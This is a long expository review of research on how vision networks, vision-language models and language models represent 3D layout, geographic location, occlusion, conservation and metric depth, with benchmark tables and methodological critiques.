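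To compare VGGT with human reaction times, the researchers found the earliest of its 24 layers at which the similarity between representations identified the odd picture in that layer and in every later one. People took about 3.2 seconds on the group of trials they solved fastest and 4.2 seconds on the slowest, and their average time rose by about 31 milliseconds for each extra layer the network needed. The correlation was 0.80 across groups, but grouping averages away most of the variation between individual trials. After the researchers controlled for VGGT's confidence, the remaining correlation was only 0.16. They caution that people move their eyes between the pictures while the network makes a single pass through its layers, so both may take longer on hard trials without solving them in the same way.

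*On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) reports that a small probe recovered the *fundamental matrix*, which relates two views of a scene, from VGGT and two other multi-view networks. A point in one photograph could lie at any distance along its line of sight, which appears as a line in a second photograph. The fundamental matrix F specifies where that line falls. If x and x′ are the positions of the same point in the two photographs, then x′ᵀ F x = 0. In VGGT, the matrix became much easier to recover over a few of the middle layers. Training never used the matrix as a target, but it did teach the networks about camera positions, from which the matrix can largely be calculated. The result therefore confirms that the networks represent how two views relate, but it is less surprising than if they had learned geometry from pictures alone.

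Bonnen and colleagues think their findings support the view that people come to perceive shape through general learning, without built-in knowledge of objects. VGGT is a useful example of such learning, but its training data included accurate distances and camera positions. Babies get related information from having two eyes and feeling themselves move, but in a form that is much harder to use. The researchers acknowledge both differences. A closer test would train a network on the information a baby receives.

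### Layout from ordinary video

Video contains many views of a scene but usually comes without distances or camera positions. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether networks can learn 3D structure from it. They froze several networks, took their representations of four frames from each video, and trained a small transformer to predict the distance at each pixel, the camera position for each frame, and the location of every visible point in one coordinate system shared by all four frames. Predicting the shared coordinates is hardest, because the transformer has to place all four views in the same space.

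DINOv2, which processed each frame alone, was the lower reference, and Fast3R, which learns directly from images with known three-dimensional structure, was the upper one. The table gives results for five networks on videos that circle a single object and videos of large, cluttered scenes. Lower is better for points and distance. The camera score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | Object: points | Object: distance | Object: camera | Scene: points | Scene: distance | Scene: camera |
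|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (single images) | 0.559 | 0.209 | 0.508 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA (video) | 0.439 | 0.214 | 0.619 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX (video) | 0.485 | 0.231 | 0.569 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| WAN2.1-14B (video) | 0.284 | 0.151 | 0.736 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R (known 3D structure) | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.769 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

DINOv2 gave slightly better distance estimates than V-JEPA on both kinds of video, but was much worse at placing points in a shared space and at locating the camera. This fits El Banani and colleagues' finding that an image network can represent the visible surface well without connecting it to other views. The strongest generator, WAN2.1-14B, came close to Fast3R on objects and outperformed it on scenes. Fast3R had trained on the object collection but not on the scenes, which may explain why it led only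 on objects.

Size alone did not explain the generator's success. The 14-billion-parameter version of WAN2.1 had 23% less error in locating points than the 1.3-billion version, but it had also been trained on additional high-quality video. In CogVideoX, the error was 2% higher in the 5-billion-parameter version than in the 2-billion version. Aether, a version of CogVideoX trained further on three-dimensional tasks, did better than the original on scenes but slightly worse on single objects.

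As with any probe, the scores don't show that WAN2.1 itself computes a map of the scene. The answers used to score the probe came from VGGT, which received many more frames than the probe did. Where VGGT was wrong, a probe scored better if it made the same errors.

As a practical check, Huang and colleagues trained two versions of VGGT from scratch on the same modest amount of data. One started from DINO representations, as the original does, and the other from frozen WAN2.1-14B representations. The error in locating points in scenes was 2.751 with DINO and 1.034 with WAN2.1. WAN2.1 had evidently learned something from ordinary video that reduces how much a network needs to learn from three-dimensional data.

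### Surfaces behind the visible one

All of these probes score surfaces that are visible in at least one picture. A person looking at a sofa also assumes that the floor and wall continue behind it. Akola and Fouhey (2026), in *Zero-Shot Novel Depth Synthesis Using 3D Foundation Models Scene Representations*, tested for such knowledge with *layered depth images*. An ordinary depth map records the distance along each line of sight to the first surface. A layered depth image also records the distances to the surfaces behind it. For example, a line of sight through the sofa might meet its front at 2 m, its rear at 2.8 m and the wall at 3.5 m.

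The researchers used VGGT and WorldMirror, a similar multi-view network. Each network has an output stage that turns its representations into a depth map. The researchers replaced the last layer of this stage with one that gives four depths per pixel, and trained only the new layer, which acts much like a linear probe.

The baseline for comparison ignores the picture and always gives the average layered depth image of the dataset. It does better than random guessing because indoor pictures resemble each other. For example, floors usually fill the bottom of the picture and far walls the middle. The error is the average of |estimated depth − true depth| / true depth, so an estimate of 3 m for a surface at 4 m has an error of 0.25.

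| | Relative error | Share within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the dataset | 0.319 | 56.4% |
| VGGT | 0.197 | 71.7% |
| WorldMirror | 0.167 | 78.9% |

The paper says the probes halve the error, but the reduction is about 38% for VGGT and 48% for WorldMirror. In either case, the readout used information about the particular scene, not only what rooms usually look like.

It is less clear whether that information concerns hidden surfaces, because the scores combine all the layers. Both networks had already learned to estimate the distance of visible surfaces, which make up the first layer. Suppose the first layer supplied half of the scored depths. If the readout cut the error in that layer from 0.32 to 0.07 and left it at 0.32 in the others, the average would be 0.195, almost exactly VGGT's result. Akola and Fouhey's example pictures show plausible structure in the later layers,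 but separate scores for each layer would be stronger evidence.

A better baseline than the dataset average would also help. Any hidden surface must be further away than the visible one in front of it, so a program could add the average gap between layers to the visible depth and probably do better. If the networks outperformed that program on the second and later layers, they would have to infer something about what is behind the particular sofa in the image. This would still differ from the object permanence that Xie and Alanwar tested in V-JEPA 2. A network can infer from how rooms are built that a wall continues behind a sofa, but not that a ball is hidden there.

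Akola and Fouhey then built a generator, Z3D, that uses these representations to predict a depth map from a new camera position. On most test datasets, Z3D was more accurate from a single picture than a similar generator that works directly on depth maps. On the NRGBD dataset, however, the version of Z3D based on VGGT had an error of 0.260, compared with 0.192 for the depth-map generator. Z3D also lost fine detail when the new view overlapped little with the old one, which is when it has to infer the most unseen structure.

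### Which training produces which ability

A network trained only on separate photographs can represent how far away visible surfaces are and which way they face, but how well it does this depends on its training task. El Banani and colleagues found that CLIP was weak at this, as was a version trained on LAION, the collection from which Stable Diffusion learned, so CLIP's training pictures don't seem to be the cause. SigLIP, which learns from captions by a different rule, was also weak. The researchers suspect the training task but couldn't identify what about it causes the problem, and changing the architecture helped more than anything else they tried. These results don't cover how VLMs built on such networks answer questions about space in words.

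Training a network directly on depth did not guarantee better representations. MiDaS, which learns to estimate depth from photographs, did worse in El Banani and colleagues' probes than DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion, despite being a larger version of the usual architecture. To connect different views, networks seem to need training in which the same scene appears more than once. Ordinary video and collections of photographs with known camera positions both provide this, but only training on the photograph collections has so far produced human accuracy on the odd-one-out test. These comparisons all use finished networks that differ in size, data and architecture as well as in training task, so they can't isolate the effect of any one training signal.

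None of these kinds of training has yet produced reliable perspective taking. The most promising candidates are multi-view networks such as VGGT, which Linsley and colleagues did not test. VGGT estimates where the visible surfaces are, so a separate program could check whether any of them blocks the line from the green camera to the ball. To find out whether VGGT itself represents whether the camera has a clear view of the ball, researchers could train a probe on the original pictures and test it on the ones in which the camera and ball move past the object.

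## What language models know about space from text and from pictures

Text contains a lot of information about where things are. Articles about a town, for example, name its country, river and neighbours. Researchers can decode the rough locations of places from the way a language model trained only on text represents their names, although it is less clear whether the model uses this location information. Vision-language models also learn from pictures, but they often fail at basic questions about what is behind an object or whether an amount has changed.

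### A map decoded from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied Llama-2, a family of text-only models from Meta. They collected the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places, leaving out those whose Wikipedia articles had few readers. They ran each name through the model and recorded the representation of its last token (a word or piece of a word). They then fitted a linear probe by minimising

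‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where each row of A is the representation of one place, the same row of Y holds its latitude and longitude, and W contains the probe's weights. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places.

On held-out places around the world, the linear probe reached an R² of 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 and 0.91 for the 70-billion-parameter version. A nonlinear probe raised the larger model's score only slightly, to 0.93. For places within New York City, the linear probe's R² on the larger model was only 0.36. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three-dimensional coordinates. The average error, measured in a straight line through the Earth, was 535 miles. This excludes about 7,000 places whose country the model got wrong.

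These scores don't establish that the models contain a map. Gurnee and Tegmark note that Llama-2 might instead represent only the country each place is in. Suppose one internal number is 1 for places in Japan and 0 for all others, and another does the same for Brazil. The probe could multiply the first by 36 and the second by −10, which would put every Japanese place at 36° north and every Brazilian one at 10° south. The model would contain only country labels, and the geography would come from the coordinates used to fit the probe.

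To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes without any places from one country, then used them to predict locations in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would average 0.5. For the largest Llama-2, the average rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when they left the country out. The probe usually placed the missing country in the right direction but not in the right location. They call this weak evidence for a real map, because labels for regions larger than a country could have the same effect.

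### How much word associations explain

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested a simpler explanation, that places near each other appear in text with similar words. GloVe, an older method, gives each word a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words it appears with. Barenholtz averaged these lists over the words in each place name and fitted the same kind of probe to the averages. Wikipedia2Vec, a similar method, also has a separate list for each Wikipedia article, so it can distinguish two towns with the same name. The table compares both methods with two language models on 5,984 places. The last column shows how well each probe ordered places within their own country, with 0 meaning no relation to the true order.

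| | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 / 0.24 |

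Word associations therefore produce a blurred map on their own. Eastern places, for example, are closer to British spellings such as "organising", and western places to the names of American universities. An earlier study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), also found that fixed word lists predicted city coordinates about as well as the language models of the time. Gurnee and Tegmark thought those models were too small to be informative. Llama-2 is much more precise, even though the comparison favours Wikipedia2Vec, which was given the identity of each place and trained on the encyclopedia the dataset came from.

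R² is also a poor measure of a world map. Barenholtz calculated that giving every place the average position of its country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2, so a high score mostly reflects knowing the country. When Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, every method did worse on that continent's places than guessing their average position.

Llama-2 does contain some location information finer than the country. Barenholtz removed everything from its representations that a weighted sum could predict from the country, and a new probe could still order places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the fixed word lists could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. This suggests that the model has learned more than country labels and simple word associations, though what remains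 could still be labels for provinces or regions.

### Testing whether a model uses location

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that their probes can't show whether Llama-2 uses the locations. They looked for evidence of use in individual neurons, the units inside each layer. When they switched off one location-sensitive neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model, the model became much worse at predicting "Europe" in a passage that described Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. They listed only the passages on which the model's predictions worsened most, so these examples don't show how much the neuron matters in general.

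Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the decoded location in GPT-Neo, a text-only model with 1.3 billion parameters. They asked it to complete sentences of the form "<city> is located in the country of", and changed the city's representation *h* at the twelfth layer in repeated steps:

new h = h − ∂L/∂h

where L is the probe's error. Each step brings the decoded location closer to the true one, and reversing the sign moves it further away. After 80 steps towards the true location, the model named the right country only about 0.2 percentage points more often. After 80 steps away from it, accuracy fell almost to zero.

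The large drop could be due to general damage, because repeatedly increasing an error can push a representation far outside its normal range. In a more specific experiment, they trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then moved Tokyo's decoded location towards Buenos Aires at an earlier layer. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan and China, though not by enough to change its answer. Random changes did not affect its accuracy. So later layers evidently depend on the location information the probe found.

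But both experiments asked for the country, and a model with only country labels could respond in the same way. A better test would move a city within its country and ask whether it is north of another city. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) raises a different objection, that Chen and colleagues should not have judged GPT-Neo by whether its answers were true. The paper argues that because the model learned only to predict text, it succeeds when it produces a likely continuation.

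Other researchers have edited the positions of objects instead of cities. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) identified directions in a language model's representations that corresponded to relations such as "right". The researchers added one of these directions to the last token's representation just before the model answered a question about where an object was. The answer matched the added direction 74.3% of the time. The edit may have moved the object in an internal layout, or it may only have made the word "right" more likely. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether the model's answers about other objects in the scene change consistently.

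### The same puzzles as pictures and as text

If text alone can teach a model this much about location, a VLM's spatial mistakes might come from how it processes pictures. *Knowing Is Not Seeing. Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, compared text and picture input on puzzles designed to test physical problem solving in people. People and models played the same 28 levels with the same number of attempts. People passed 61% of levels on average within four attempts, or about 17 of the 28. The best VLM without access to the code describing the game state solved 9, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 23 when it received the state as structured text.

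The levels, rules and number of attempts were the same, so at least one model could plan well enough to solve most of the puzzles. A lack of physical knowledge therefore can't fully explain the poor scores from pictures. However, even with the text, only Gemini 3 Pro outperformed people, so the other models may have had trouble with planning too. The 9 is also the best result among several models, so it doesn't necessarily measure how much Gemini 3 Pro gained from the text.

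How the text helped is less clear. It may have kept the model from misidentifying objects, or given it exact positions that nobody could read from a picture. With exact numbers, a model can also calculate where a ball will go, whereas people looking at the screen use quick intuition. The paper concludes that text, not vision, unlocks physical reasoning, but it is safer to conclude only that the game state in text was enough for one model to solve most of the levels.

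Researchers could separate these causes by asking a model to write down the game state from a picture, scoring that description, and then having the model play from it. *Seeing Without Understanding* describes tests of this general kind for board games such as chess, which separate misreading the board from failing to understand the rules or think ahead. When the models misread a board, they tended to misplace neighbouring pieces in the same direction. Such a misreading could lead a model to choose a bad move even if its reasoning was perfect.

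### Hidden objects, reflections and rearrangements

VLMs from 2024 had trouble even with the arrangement of objects in plain view. Gao, Pi and colleagues (*Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, 2025) asked questions such as where a black sphere was relative to a purple cube when seen from the front. GPT-4o was right 55% of the time in one simulator and 59% in another, compared with 90% and 100% for people. It scored 30% and 29% when asked which path a moving object had followed, and guessing would score 25%.

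A study from May 2026 tested newer models on harder questions. Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma (2026), in *Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?*, used an image generator to make realistic indoor scenes, which people then checked. They wrote 3,034 questions about these scenes, of three main kinds:

- **Occlusion.** The model has to imagine removing a named object and list what would come into view. If a vase hides part of a book and nothing else does, the book belongs on the list.
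- **Reflection.** The model has to list the objects whose reflections appear on a shiny surface in the picture.
- **Rearrangement.** The model receives a target order for a group of visible objects and has to find the one swap that produces it, without making any objects overlap.

The researchers added two more versions of the occlusion test to check that failures did not depend on how they asked the question. In one, they asked for the smallest set of objects to remove to reveal a given object. In the other, they asked what would be visible if an object became transparent. A harder version of the rearrangement test required several swaps. Trained annotators graded every answer, and the table gives the percentage correct.

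| | Remove one object | Smallest set to remove | Make transparent | Reflection | One swap | Several swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 7 | 97 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 | 24 | 4 | 93 | 77 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-397B | 23 | 36 | 25 | 2 | 95 | 93 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 21 | 14 | 15 | 2 | 81 | 67 |
| GLM-4.6V | 15 | 9 | 11 | 2 | 77 | 72 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 68 | 53 |

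Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that the models lack a representation of what is in front of what. The agreement between the three occlusion tests supports this, since a model that had only misunderstood one question should have done better on the others. The models scored well on rearrangement and rarely proposed swaps that would make objects collide, but as the researchers acknowledge, a model can often find a swap from a list of the objects in order, so these scores don't show that the models understand depth.

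The grading accounts for some of the gap. An answer about removal, transparency or reflections had to include every correct object and nothing else, while a swap question has one short answer. If a model identified each of three hidden objects correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it would produce a complete list only 42% of the time (0.75³). All three occlusion tests used strict grading and generated pictures, so their agreement can't rule out either as a cause. Human scores under the same rules would help separate these explanations.

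Training for robotics did not solve the problem. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a related model with extra training in spatial reasoning, correctly answered 14% of 200 occlusion and reflection questions. The test used only questions that Gemini 3.1 had got wrong, so the figure doesn't show which model is better overall.

The researchers also looked inside Qwen3-VL-8B, which has a stage called the merger that compresses the image encoder's output before the language model receives it. They damaged parts of the visual input, then restored the original internal values at different stages. Restoring them inside the encoder helped, but restoring them at the merger did not, so they suggest that spatial information becomes inaccessible at the merger.

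Their evidence from attention is weaker. When the model gave wrong answers, under 5% of its attention to the picture went to the region containing the right answers. The researchers compare this with an even three-way split between that region, the named object and everything else. But the region with the right answers may cover only a small part of the picture, so 5% could be close to chance. They also analysed only wrong answers, so we can't tell whether attention differs when the model is right.

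All of these scores come from models available by May 2026, and later models may do better.

### Whether an amount has changed

Piaget also studied *conservation*, the understanding that an amount can stay the same while its appearance changes. For example, pouring water into a taller glass raises its level but doesn't add any water. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, March 2026) tested 112 VLMs on videos about number, length, size and volume. The amount stayed the same in 192 videos and changed in 192 matched controls. The models received 3 to 16 frames from each video and chose from three answers, one of which was that the amounts were the same.

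The models' average accuracy ranged from about 20% to 69%, and most scored only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing. Six people averaged 98% on a sample of the questions. The controls matter because a model that always answered "the same" would get every conserving video right and every control wrong, for an average of 50%. Many models leaned toward that answer, and models that did better on conserving videos tended to do worse on the controls (a correlation of −0.51). When Luo and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model got both videos right, 82 of the 112 models scored below 10%. Guessing independently on each video would get 11% of pairs right.

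More frames, different instructions and frames chosen by people did not help. In further controls, the text of the questions alone biased the models toward the answer "the same". Adding the actual frames lowered accuracy when conserving and changing cases were weighted equally.

Luo and colleagues attribute the failures to poor tracking of changes over time. That is plausible for volume, where a viewer has to see the liquid being poured. But the models showed the same pattern for number and length, which a person can usually judge from the final frame by comparing two rows of coins or two straws. The models must therefore fail partly because they compare visible amounts poorly or habitually give the familiar answer. These problems may also contribute to VLMs' near-chance scores on impossible videos.

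### Learning by trial and error

People learn about space partly by moving through it, and they seldom write down what everyone already knows. Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, compared 18 vision-language models with 2,043 people who described 40 unpublished photographs. The models, which included GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came close to people in naming objects and types of scene. Their answers differed more from people's on questions about possible actions, such as where one could sit or how to guide a blind person through the scene. Newer models and models given explicit spatial information did no better.

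The researchers also found that captions in image collections rarely describe what a person could do in a scene. This fits the idea that the training data leave out what is obvious to anyone with a body. However, the study measured how similar the models' answers were to people's, so a model would also score lower for choosing an unusual but sensible place to sit.

If the models fall short because they lack experience of acting, practice might help. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (February 2026) tested this in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, using Qwen3-VL-8B and simulated towers of two to four blocks. In one task, the model had to judge whether a tower was stable. In the others, it had to move a misplaced top block to the centre, slide a block on the floor to the centre, or lift a block from the floor onto the tower.

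One group of models learned by trial and error. For each picture, a model produced 16 answers and received a score for each, and training made the better answers more likely. For the top block, a move that left the tower stable scored

20 × e^(−d²)

where d is the distance from the best position. A perfect move scored 20, and a stable one at a distance of 0.5 scored 15.6. Moves that left the tower unstable scored between −2 and 0. The other group learned from worked examples of the best answer. The table shows average scores after 10,000 training steps, with a maximum of 1 for judging stability and 20 for the other tasks.

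| Trained to | Tested on | Trial and error | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | Same task | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Centre the top block | Same task | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Lift the floor block | Same task | 17.3 | 19.9 |
| Judge stability | Centring the top block | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Lift the floor block | Sliding the floor block | 5.4 | 19.3 |
| Centre the top block | Sliding the floor block | −0.2 | −0.3 |
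| Lift the floor block | Centring the top block | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Both groups learned their own task almost perfectly, and trial and error gave no general advantage. Some skill carried over between tasks with the same kind of picture. The models trained to lift the floor block had also learned how far to move it sideways. The trial-and-error model scored only 5.4 on sliding, partly because it kept giving two numbers when the task asked for one. Counting only its valid answers raised the score to 12.8. But almost no skill carried over between the top-block and floor-block tasks, although both required moving a block to the centre. The models had apparently learned which numbers to give for a certain kind of picture.

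This is a limited test of learning through interaction. The model made one move per picture and received a score, but it never watched a tower fall or corrected a bad move, both of which a child does when playing with blocks. The researchers could also decode a tower's stability from the model's internal representations, but neither kind of training taught the model to use that information reliably on new tasks.

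## How models judge size and distance

A single photograph offers two simple ways to work out how far away a car is. A viewer who knows the car's real height can use the pinhole formula, which gives distance = focal length × real height / image height. The other method uses the point where the tyres touch the road. It requires flat ground and a camera at a known height, but no knowledge of the object:

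distance = focal length × camera height / pixels between the horizon and the contact point

The earlier car is 1.5 m high and its image is 70 pixels high, so with a focal length of 700 pixels the first method gives a distance of 15 m. If the camera is 1.2 m above the road and the tyres touch the road 56 pixels below the horizon, the second method also gives 700 × 1.2 / 56 = 15 m. Because the two methods agree in ordinary pictures, researchers can't tell from a network's accuracy on those pictures which method it has learned. To find out, they have to make pictures in which the two methods give different distances.

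### Moving and resizing cars

*How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) describes an early experiment of this kind. It used pictures from KITTI, a driving dataset recorded with a camera fixed to a car. The researchers cut out cars, pasted each one into an empty lane in another picture, and simulated distances from one to three times the original. At twice the distance, a car's image should be half as tall, and the point where it touches the road should be half as far below the horizon. The researchers changed both size and position in one set of pictures, only size in another, and only position in a third. The table shows how four depth networks of the time responded as the simulated distance grew.

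| Image of the car | Contact point | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | Moves towards the horizon | About right in three networks, too large in the fourth |
| Stays the same size | Moves towards the horizon | Roughly right, but somewhat too large in three networks and too small in one |
| Shrinks | Stays in place | No change in any network |

The networks evidently relied on ground position to judge distance. Some had learned from video and one, MonoDepth, from pairs of pictures taken side by side, so the preference probably didn't come from one training method. Size still had some influence, as MonoDepth's estimates varied more when a car's size didn't match its position.

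The networks' answers in the last row may be reasonable. A car that shrinks without moving up the picture looks the same as a smaller car at the original distance, and the answers fit that interpretation. In this experiment, the usual size of cars had no measurable effect on the networks' distance estimates when it conflicted with ground position. People seem to use both cues. Van Dijk and de Croon describe an earlier study in which the apparent size of cubes affected how far away people judged them to be, even though nobody had told them the cubes' real size.

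A network that judges distance by where objects touch the ground should be able to handle objects it has never seen, provided it can find that point of contact. In a preliminary version of the paper, van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, and MonoDepth's depth map showed mostly empty road in their place. When they added a dark shadow beneath each object, like the one under nearly every car in KITTI, MonoDepth detected both, although it cut the fridge off at the gap between its two doors. It also detected a plain black triangle. A strong edge at the bottom and sides mattered most for detection.

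### When ground position misleads

The point where an object touches the ground is a good cue to its distance in KITTI because the roads are mostly flat and the camera hardly moves relative to the car it is mounted on. The cue becomes misleading if the camera tilts and the network doesn't correct for this. Tilting the camera up by one degree moves everything in the picture down by about 12 pixels (700 × tan 1°). A car 15 m away then touches the road about 68 pixels below the horizon's usual position, so a network that assumes the usual horizon will estimate the car's distance at about 12.3 m.

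The same tilt causes a larger error for more distant objects. A car at 60 m touches the road 14 pixels below the horizon. After the tilt, that point is about 26 pixels below the horizon's usual position, and the estimated distance falls to 32 m.

To imitate camera tilt, van Dijk and de Croon cropped the pictures up to 30 pixels higher or lower, equivalent to a tilt of two to three degrees. They measured how far the horizon moved in each network's depth map. All four networks underestimated the shift. In MonoDepth, the horizon moved 0.71 pixels for each pixel it should have moved. If MonoDepth corrected its estimates for cars by the same proportion, a one-degree tilt would make the car at 15 m appear at 14.1 m. The networks also underestimated sideways tilts of up to 10 degrees.

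A change in camera height causes a similar problem. When the camera is 2.4 m above the road, a car 15 m away touches the road 112 pixels below the horizon in the image. A network trained with the camera at 1.2 m would estimate the car's distance as 7.5 m. *CHARM3R* (2025) predicts this pattern mathematically for networks trained at one camera height and confirms it for a car detector in a driving simulator. The detector underestimated distances when the camera was higher than in training and overestimated them when it was lower.

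One remedy is to give the network information about the camera's position and tilt. *DAPM* (2026) does this for drones, whose height and tilt vary constantly. A program uses the camera's height, forward and sideways tilt, and field of view to calculate how far away flat ground would be at every pixel. The network receives this map as an extra input, but its distance estimates can differ from the map because real ground is uneven and measurements of the drone's position contain errors. For road vehicles, which have a steadier viewpoint, *GVDepth* (2024) combines the known position of the ground with the sizes of familiar objects, so its network doesn't have to rely on one cue.

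### Unknown focal length

Both distance formulas also contain the focal length. A car at 30 m with a focal length of 1,400 pixels produces the same 70-pixel image as a car at 15 m with a focal length of 700 pixels. Many older networks avoided this problem by estimating only *relative depth*, or how distances in a picture compare with one another. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) contrasts this with *metric depth*, the distance in real units such as metres.

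*What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways that recent metric models deal with focal length. Some, such as Metric3D-v2, treat every picture as if it came from a standard camera and then convert the result. For example, if the network estimates 15 m using a standard focal length of 700 pixels, and the true focal length is 1,400 pixels, the converted distance is 15 × 1,400 / 700 = 30 m. Someone must supply the true focal length, though a related model, Depth Pro, can estimate it from the picture. UniDepthV2 and UniK3D instead estimate the direction of each pixel's line of sight and use these directions to help estimate depth.

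Another group of models, including MoGe-2 and MoGe-3, predicts the three-dimensional shape of the scene and calculates the focal length from it. Suppose the network places a point 1 m to the right of the camera's line of sight and 10 m ahead, and the point appears 70 pixels to the right of the picture's centre. The focal length must then be 70 × 10 / 1 = 700 pixels. The predicted points never all give exactly the same focal length, so the program finds the one that fits them best overall. *MetricAnything* (2026) also uses this method, assuming that the optical centre is in the middle of the picture.

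These methods still depend on the cameras in the training data. *FoundationGeo* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply when a camera's settings fall outside the training range, and adds computer-generated pictures with many focal lengths to cover more settings. According to *UniDAC* (2026), earlier metric models also do poorly on very wide-angle pictures.

### The right shape at the wrong scale

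Jiang and colleagues tested 11 recent metric models on 4,406 pictures of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes. They counted a picture as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels had an estimate within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The table gives failure rates, averaged over seven datasets, for the seven models that work with or without a known focal length. The last column shows how many pictures would still fail if all the estimated distances in each picture were multiplied by the best single correction.

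| | Focal length unknown | Focal length known | Known, after correcting scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoGe-3 | 23.8% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| MoGe-2 | 20.5% | 8.1% | 0.2% |
| MetricAnything-PointMap | 11.2% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| FoundationGeo | 15.4% | 9.7% | 0.2% |
| UniK3D | 15.0% | 9.8% | 0.1% |
| UniDepthV2 | 21.6% | 14.4% | 0.1% |
| Depth Pro | 44.0% | 31.4% | 0.4% |

Across all the models, 78.8% of failures were wrong only in scale. Suppose that three surfaces are 2, 4 and 6 m away and a model estimates 1.5, 3 and 4.5 m. The picture fails, but the shape of the scene is correct, and multiplying the estimates by 1.33 corrects every distance. The scoring accounts for part of the high share of scale errors, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, because a scale error of more than 25% makes a whole picture fail, while an error in shape has to affect half the pixels. The correction also uses the true distances,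 which a robot would not have.

A model's errors in scale can be consistent or vary from picture to picture. On a dataset called DIODE, Metric3D-v2 overestimated distances by nearly the same factor, about 1.5, in every picture. It failed on almost all of them, but one correction for the whole dataset would have fixed most of the errors. MoGe-2 had almost no average bias on DIODE, yet it failed on 19.1% of the pictures because its scale was too large in some and too small in others, which no single correction would fix.

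For nearly every picture, at least one model and setting produced an acceptable result, so always choosing the best one would give a failure rate of 0.2%. With 18 sets of estimates to choose from, some will be right by luck, so this low rate may not mean that most pictures contain enough information about scale.

Many of the pictures that most models failed on showed a bare table. In one dataset, a robot arm had filmed the same tables along the same path with and without objects on them, and adding objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 models. The models may be using the familiar sizes of the objects to judge scale, which would make them different from the networks van Dijk and de Croon tested. But objects also add texture and edges, which may help in other ways. Researchers could isolate the effect of size by shrinking the objects in the pictures while leaving their contact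 points in place, as van Dijk and de Croon did with cars.

A picture can also contain physical information about absolute distance. *DfD-GS* (2026) uses focus blur, which depends on how far an object is from the plane of focus. If the lens is known, the amount of blur can help determine the scale of a scene, even when nothing in the scene has a familiar size.

### Higher in the picture, further away

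Vision-language models seem to use a cruder version of the ground-position cue. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about which of two objects is further from the camera. In photographs, the further object is usually higher. On CV-Bench-3D, a common test, this was true in 363 questions and false in 65, excluding those where the objects were at nearly the same height. A model that always chose the higher object would therefore get 85% of these questions right without estimating any distances.

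All the models that Min and colleagues tested did worse when the further object was lower in the picture than the nearer one. The largest, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 98.1% on CV-Bench-3D when the further object was higher, as is usual, and 90.8% when it was lower. On EmbSpatial-Bench, it scored 73.3% and 41.7%. Pictures in which the further object is lower may be harder for other reasons, so the researchers also built computer-generated scenes of a tunnel. They kept two objects at fixed distances from the camera and moved them around the floor, walls and ceiling, so that height no longer indicated distance.

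Each answer's score was the probability the model gave to the correct choice of yes or no, so a model with no preference would score 0.5. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 0.78 when the further object was higher and 0.36 when it was lower. The second score is well below 0.5, which means the model tended to choose the wrong answer, as one would expect if it was relying on height.

People use height more flexibly. Van Dijk and de Croon describe an experiment from 1966 in which people reversed the rule when the background looked like a ceiling, and saw lower objects as further away. This is correct for objects attached to a ceiling, because a ceiling appears to descend towards the horizon.

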